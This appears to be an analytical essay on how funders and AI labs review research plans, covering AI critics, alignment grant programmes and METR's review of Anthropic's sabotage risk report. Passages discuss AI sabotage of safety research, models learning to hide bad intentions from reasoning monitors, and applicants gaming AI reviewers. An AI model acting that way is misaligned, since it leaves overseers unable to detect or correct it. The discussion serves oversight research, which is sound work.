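In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, most systems made clearly false claims in fewer than 10% of their objections to papers without planted errors. GiveWell found about 85% of its critiques not useful, which is compatible with the lower figure because an objection can be true without being useful. The lower figure also excludes vague or debatable complaints, and AI judges made most of the decisions about which claims were false. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. The judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics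 and 67% in machine learning.

Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three were clearly false. Research plans, like papers, have real faults, so a funder that rejected every plan to which an AI critic had a valid objection would probably reject almost all of them. An objection should count against a plan only if someone can explain how the fault it identifies would stop the project from achieving its aim.

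*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed. Human experts then quickly check whether to reject them. This check can catch good proposals that the models wrongly flagged, but not flawed ones that they passed, so later reviewers shouldn't treat a pass as a good sign.

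### When AI also wrote the plan

Many of the plans funders receive will be partly written by AI. Thorne and colleagues note that British research funders let applicants use AI for drafting but forbid reviewers to use it. If the detector team had asked a model to design its study, the model might have overlooked the problem with the orders, and could easily overlook it again as a reviewer. The evidence on this is indirect. Ebadian and colleagues tested whether models recognise flaws in other designs, and point out that a model can be better at judging designs than at producing them, or the reverse.

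AI reviewers may also favour AI writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched papers by people. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis in which differences in quality explained a similar apparent preference. It argues that AI reviewers could do harm even without such a bias, because if they can't tell good work from bad, they will reward whatever is easy to produce and suits the reviewer.

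A funder can reduce the risk of shared blind spots by asking applicants which model they used and choosing a critic model from another company. This helps only partly, since models from different families still shared many errors in Li and Hai's experiment. A human reviewer who reads the plan before seeing the AI's comments is a better safeguard, because a long, polished list of objections can make the review seem complete.

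### Plans written to please an AI reviewer

Applicants can run the same models as the funder and revise a plan until the objections stop. *Review Arcade* (2026) simulates authors who do this with papers, and warns that review scores may stop reflecting quality once authors write to raise them. Some of this revision does improve the plan. If the detector team learns from a model's review that its test records all come from agents under orders, and adds some that don't, the funder gets a better project at almost no extra cost.

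The team could also add a sentence saying that ordered sabotage is a standard substitute for real sabotage. This wouldn't fix the experiment, but Ebadian's results suggest that it might satisfy some models. A funder could keep its prompts private, though applicants can probably guess most of what they contain. It could also ask for the first draft along with the final one and check whether the team changed the experiment or only its description.

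## Reviewing alignment grants and laboratory projects

The Alignment Project is an international fund for alignment research, led by a British government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant was therefore about £450,000.

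### How three funders choose projects

UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria. A project must be relevant to the fund's aims, feasible within its time and budget, innovative, and actionable, meaning that someone can use the results. The team, with the resources it requests, must also be likely to deliver the project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) specifies that an application must pass all five. Under this strict rule, if assessors wrongly failed a sound plan on each criterion 5% of the time, and these errors were independent, they would stop about 23% of sound plans.

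The sabotage detector would probably pass, because it has clear objectives, a definite method, a realistic budget and an obvious user. None of the five criteria covers whether passing the final test would show that the project had met its aim.

Most applicants were rejected at the first stage on the basis of a short form, and they made up about 19 in every 20 rejections. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. The published timetable gave assessors one week, and reading 800 forms takes 200 hours even at 15 minutes each. At this stage, a reviewer can spot an irrelevant or impossible project but has little chance of finding a flaw in the method.

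Each shortlisted team then had three to four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who advised it on methods, risks, feasibility and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the finished proposals. The sponsor could not sit on the assessment panel, "to avoid advocacy bias". The rule is sensible because anyone who has spent a month improving a plan will want it to succeed. But the sponsor may also know the plan's weak points better than anyone on the panel, so AISI could keep the rule and ask each sponsor to write a page on any remaining doubts.

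AISI's guidance gives nobody the task of arguing against a proposal. Sponsors try to strengthen it, and panel members judge it against the criteria. Panel members can point out a fatal flaw if they notice one, but nobody is required to look for one.

The fund has some protection after the award. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, and it can end the grant or ask for some of the money back if the team cannot finish. As at ARPA-E, these terms help only with flaws that cause missed milestones.

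When AISI announced the 60 grants, it promised to open a second round in summer 2026. AISI now says on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. About 700 rejected teams received no individual feedback, so they have no list of objections to answer and, for now, no second round to apply to.

Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, relies more on individual grantmakers. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page advertising fellowships for junior grantmakers on the team. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for safety research, first submitted just 300 words, and the funder then invited promising applicants to send a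 fuller plan. It expected to decide on small grants after a short video call, and to discuss larger ones further to address "our biggest concerns and uncertainties".

An investigator looks into each proposal and submits it for approval, which usually takes one or two weeks. Coefficient Giving reports that internal discussions occasionally lead to substantial revisions, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire.

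The 2025 call doesn't mention a separate critic. An investigator who asks about the biggest concerns does part of a critic's job, but may also have a stake in the project. Grantmakers on the team help to start new projects and even new organisations. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, written by one of them, plays down the idea that grantmaking is mostly sorting through proposals. People who helped to create a project will find it hard to argue against it.

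Even very large grants can be confirmed quickly. In July 2026 Resolution, an alignment nonprofit established the month before, announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project planned to take eight to ten weeks over grants that were mostly under £1 million.

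The review may have been thorough despite its speed, since a funder may have followed the researchers' work for years. Coefficient Giving also made $52 million of the money conditional on hiring and computing needs. This limits the waste if Resolution grows slowly, but neither condition depends on whether its research is working.

Manifund, a smaller funder, uses a lighter system in which individuals called regrantors choose projects themselves. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes this system as fast and low-friction, and lists "taste" among the qualities of a good regrantor. As in the earlier model where any reviewer can fund a plan, an unusual idea needs only one supporter, but there are also fewer checks to stop a bad one.

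Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme because giving is "hits-based". In its example, four people granted $143,000 in 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. One great success can make up for many failed grants. But winning a larger grant is not a research result, and we can't tell from a list of successes whether a review would have prevented the failures.

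### How Anthropic and METR reviewed a risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a permanent team that looks for faults in its safety work. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader calls it a "second line of defense". Other staff test new models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards, and write reports on both. The stress-testing team looks for flaws in those reports. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy use the team's comments when making the final decisions about releasing models. The team also does its own research, creating misbehaving models to use as test cases.

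In 2025, Anthropic piloted a fuller review with an outside organisation. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as tampering with safety research. The stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the argument. Anthropic gave both groups all the text it removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). The table draws on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

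| | Stress-testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same information as the report's authors | The full report, a draft of the internal review, written answers and calls with staff |
| Independence | Anthropic employees, separate from the report's authors | No financial relationship, but a nondisclosure agreement and a company check before publication |
| Outcome | Agreed with the conclusion but not with some of the framing | Agreed that the risk was low, with three significant and nine minor objections remaining |

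METR's access had limits. To check for misrepresentations, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into earlier ones. Anthropic's check before publication, meant to catch confidential information, led to no changes.

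The most productive step was probably a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which people can monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises such signs, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR might well have missed this if it had only asked in general whether the monitoring worked.

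An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version contained 3 and 9. So the review clearly improved the document, though nobody knows how many serious errors both groups missed. Neither group could have stopped a release, because Opus 4 had come out in May, five months before the reviews, and the company's policy did not yet depend on the report.

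METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and advises readers to start with its review of the version it originally received. Outsiders can therefore see which problems METR found before Anthropic fixed them. This is a better record than the one for the 2025 report, for which METR published only the number of earlier issues.

METR also had good access in 2026, when it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). A separate agreement, for an investigation of incidents in cybersecurity tests, goes further: Anthropic gives METR wide-ranging access for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

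All these reviews concern models that already exist, as did METR's work with OpenAI on GPT-5, which used a similar list of assumptions. Laboratories mostly decide in private which research projects get computing time, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone argues against the plans. METR's list would be easy to adapt to research plans, though. A team could write down the five assumptions its plan depends on, and a reviewer could ask for the evidence behind each.

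### What makes alignment plans hard to review

Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of success comparable to patient survival in a cancer trial, partly because many of them want to prevent behaviour that today's models rarely or never show. They often study stand-ins, such as models trained to misbehave. METR criticised Anthropic's report on this point. Auditors had caught the hidden misbehaviour in some test models, but METR found this unsurprising because the behaviour was common and easy to trigger. It thought the result was weak evidence that the company would catch something subtler.

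Many alignment experiments use a stand-in, so a reviewer could raise this objection to almost any plan, and a panel that always treated it as fatal would block much of the field's research. The objection is worth acting on if the reviewer can name a specific difference between the stand-in and the real thing and explain how it would change the result. In the detector plan, the difference is that the agent's notes mention an order.

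Some aims also make it almost impossible for a project to fail. Resolution will use its grant to speed up progress on alignment "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Proof of a real obstacle would be valuable, but a funder can't distinguish a useful negative result from a project that went wrong unless both sides agree beforehand what each would look like.

Few people know enough to review this work, and many of them know each other. Evan Hubinger, for instance, co-wrote Anthropic's internal review and was also one of the four people behind the first grant to Timaeus. That isn't improper, but a panel drawn from a small field will often include the applicants' friends, rivals or future employers.

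The panel will probably also share the applicants' assumptions. Coefficient Giving admits that the topics in its 2025 call were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". This is hard to avoid, because a funder can't judge work it doesn't understand. But an expert from another field may contribute more to the review than another specialist would, even if explaining the basics takes an hour.

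OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the grant as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. But each partner may score proposals by its own criteria, and a company might prefer research that suits its products or is unlikely to embarrass it. There is no evidence that this has happened. Even without pressure from a company, a reviewer who hopes to work there may be less critical of projects it likes.

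These conflicts of interest may become more common. According to Resolution, an "enormous influx" of donations could come through the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A joint fund could publish which partner paid for each grant and keep a company's staff away from proposals to study that company's models.

Someone reviewing a company laboratory's plan may need to know how the company trains its models, which the company wants to hide from competitors. Anthropic removed details of its data filtering and training methods from the public report, and METR could not publish the answers to its list of assumptions. A university team may design an experiment on a commercial model without knowing something about the model's training that makes the results meaningless, and its reviewers won't know either.

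AI agents can now write the code for a small study and run it overnight, so researchers can run many experiments instead of debating them. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on "semiautomated" research. Thinking Machines, another AI company, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

Small grants are rarely worth reviewing. At the flaw and hit rates in the earlier example, a £5,000 review pays for itself only if the project costs more than about £42,000, even assuming the review never stops a sound project. The largest Thinking Machines grant is worth about £37,000, so the funder may as well let the team run the experiment.

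Cheap experiments help less if they test the wrong thing, as a small version of the sabotage detector would. A reviewer with only an hour should therefore ask what the result would prove, and leave the team to test whether the method works.

### A £500,000 grant

The two arrangements that follow are reasoning from the evidence on other kinds of review. Nobody has tested them, and both projects are imaginary.

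Suppose a university team asks for £500,000 over a year to study debate, a method in which two AI models defend opposite answers to a question and a less knowledgeable person picks the winner. The team will run 2,000 debates on difficult medical questions. It wants to show that debate would let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The project succeeds if the judges choose the right answer at least 85% of the time.

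The plan's fatal flaw is that companies train their models to be honest, so the model defending the wrong answer may argue badly. The judges could reach 85% because that model argued weakly, and the team would learn almost nothing about a model that was trying hard to deceive them.

A small red team would suit this grant. Two reviewers would each spend three days on the plan during the month when shortlisted teams revise their proposals. By then the reviewers would have a full plan to attack, and the applicants wouldn't yet have hired anyone or promised anything to the funder. A murder board would take less time, but it would favour applicants who argue well, as debate researchers probably do.

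One reviewer should be a sincere sceptic, whom the funder can find by asking several candidates for a private verdict. The other should come from outside alignment. For this project, a psychologist who studies persuasion would be a good choice. Neither the sponsor nor anyone from the company whose models the team will use should be a reviewer. Both reviewers should write down their objections before they talk to each other or see an AI critic's list.

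The reviewers should mainly be told to compare the aim with the final test, then describe the most likely way the project could pass the test without achieving the aim. The psychologist would probably ask how persuasive the losing side was. The team could find out in a few days, for perhaps £1,000, by showing 50 people only the argument for the wrong answer and counting how many believe it. If almost nobody does, the team needs a more persuasive model before it runs 2,000 debates.

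The reviewers should not be able to reject the plan. Each could name up to three possibly fatal objections, and the person who controls the money would have to answer them in writing. If an experiment could settle an objection, the funder would release £50,000 for that experiment and hold back the rest of the grant. Before the team starts, the funder should write down which results would lead to a redesign, which would end the project, and who will decide. Otherwise it will probably keep paying whatever the results are, as most funders do.

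The funder should keep the first version of the plan, the objections, the replies, and each reviewer's estimate of the chance that the project will fail for the reason given. Two years later, someone who took no part in the decision would compare these records with the results. After a few rounds of 60 grants each, the funder would have a rough idea of whether its reviewers' warnings come true.

At £800 a day, the reviewers would cost £4,800 per plan. Reviewing all 101 plans on the Alignment Project's shortlist would cost about £485,000, or roughly one extra grant. It would also take 606 days of expert time, nearly three person-years. Because the field has few qualified reviewers, a funder might review only plans above a certain size or those on which its panel disagrees.

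The strongest objection to this arrangement is that sceptics may stop the field's best ideas from being funded. Panel members will read the objections, and a respected sceptic's memo could persuade them to reject an odd proposal, even though the sceptic has no veto. If a few projects produce most of the value, as Manifund believes, losing one of them could outweigh everything the funder saves on failures. Applicants may also make their plans more conventional before they apply. Releasing £50,000 first reduces these risks, because the panel can approve a plan it doubts, but doesn't remove them. A funder that mainly backs long shots could reasonably send the objections only to the applicants.

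### A laboratory project that needs a large share of computing time

Suppose a safety team at an AI company asks for 15% of the company's research computing for three months, worth £20 million. It wants to train two copies of a large model, one on ordinary data and the other on data without any discussion of how an AI might scheme against people. METR suggested in its 2025 review that Anthropic explore this kind of filtering. The team will compare how well the two models carry out sabotage in tests, and the company will use the result to decide whether to filter the training data for future products.

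The fatal flaw is that the experiment leaves out a later stage of training. Before release, another department trains every product on millions of examples written by older models, and these examples contain much of what the team plans to remove. The experiment could therefore show a large difference that would disappear in any real product. An engineer in that department knows about the examples, but nobody has asked her.

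Since the missing knowledge is in another department, the company should start with a premortem and invite someone from each team that will handle the model later. The leader should announce a specific failure: the experiment found a large effect, the company adopted the filter, and a year later its products were no safer. The engineer could then easily mention the examples.

A three-person red team would spend the next two weeks checking details that nobody can settle in a meeting, such as how much discussion of scheming remains in the filtered data. Meanwhile, the safety team could train small models with 2% of the computing time it has requested, so the review would cause little delay and the company would not have committed the other 98%.

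One member of the red team should come from a permanent group of critics like Anthropic's, and another from the department that trains the final products. The third should be an outsider under a nondisclosure agreement who is allowed to talk to any employee in private. None of them should report to the project's leader, or to anyone who would get the computing time if the project lost it.

The red team could hold back the main allocation until a named executive had answered its most serious objections in writing, but it could not cancel the project. The company would also set a checkpoint after a quarter of the computing time, and everyone would agree to a written stopping rule before the run began.

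The company should store the original plan, the objections and the answers in dated files that nobody can edit. The outsider would keep a list of the objections and could say publicly whether the company had answered them, without revealing their content. METR did something similar in 2025 when it confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions.

If a week of a researcher's time costs £20,000, the red team costs £120,000, or 0.6% of the value of the computing time. Leaving aside false stops, it would pay for itself if it prevented one wasted run in about every 160 it reviewed.

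The resources this review takes are therefore a weak reason to object to it. A much stronger objection is that the company might require it only for safety projects. Product teams would then get computing time more easily, and every doubt about a safety project would shift resources towards products. This could leave the company less safe even if the reviewers did their job perfectly.

The company could avoid this by applying the same review to every project that uses more than a set amount of computing time, whatever its purpose, and letting the outsider check that it does. If the company refused, the safety team would probably do better to hold its own premortem and ask a few trusted critics for comments than to be the only team facing a hostile panel.
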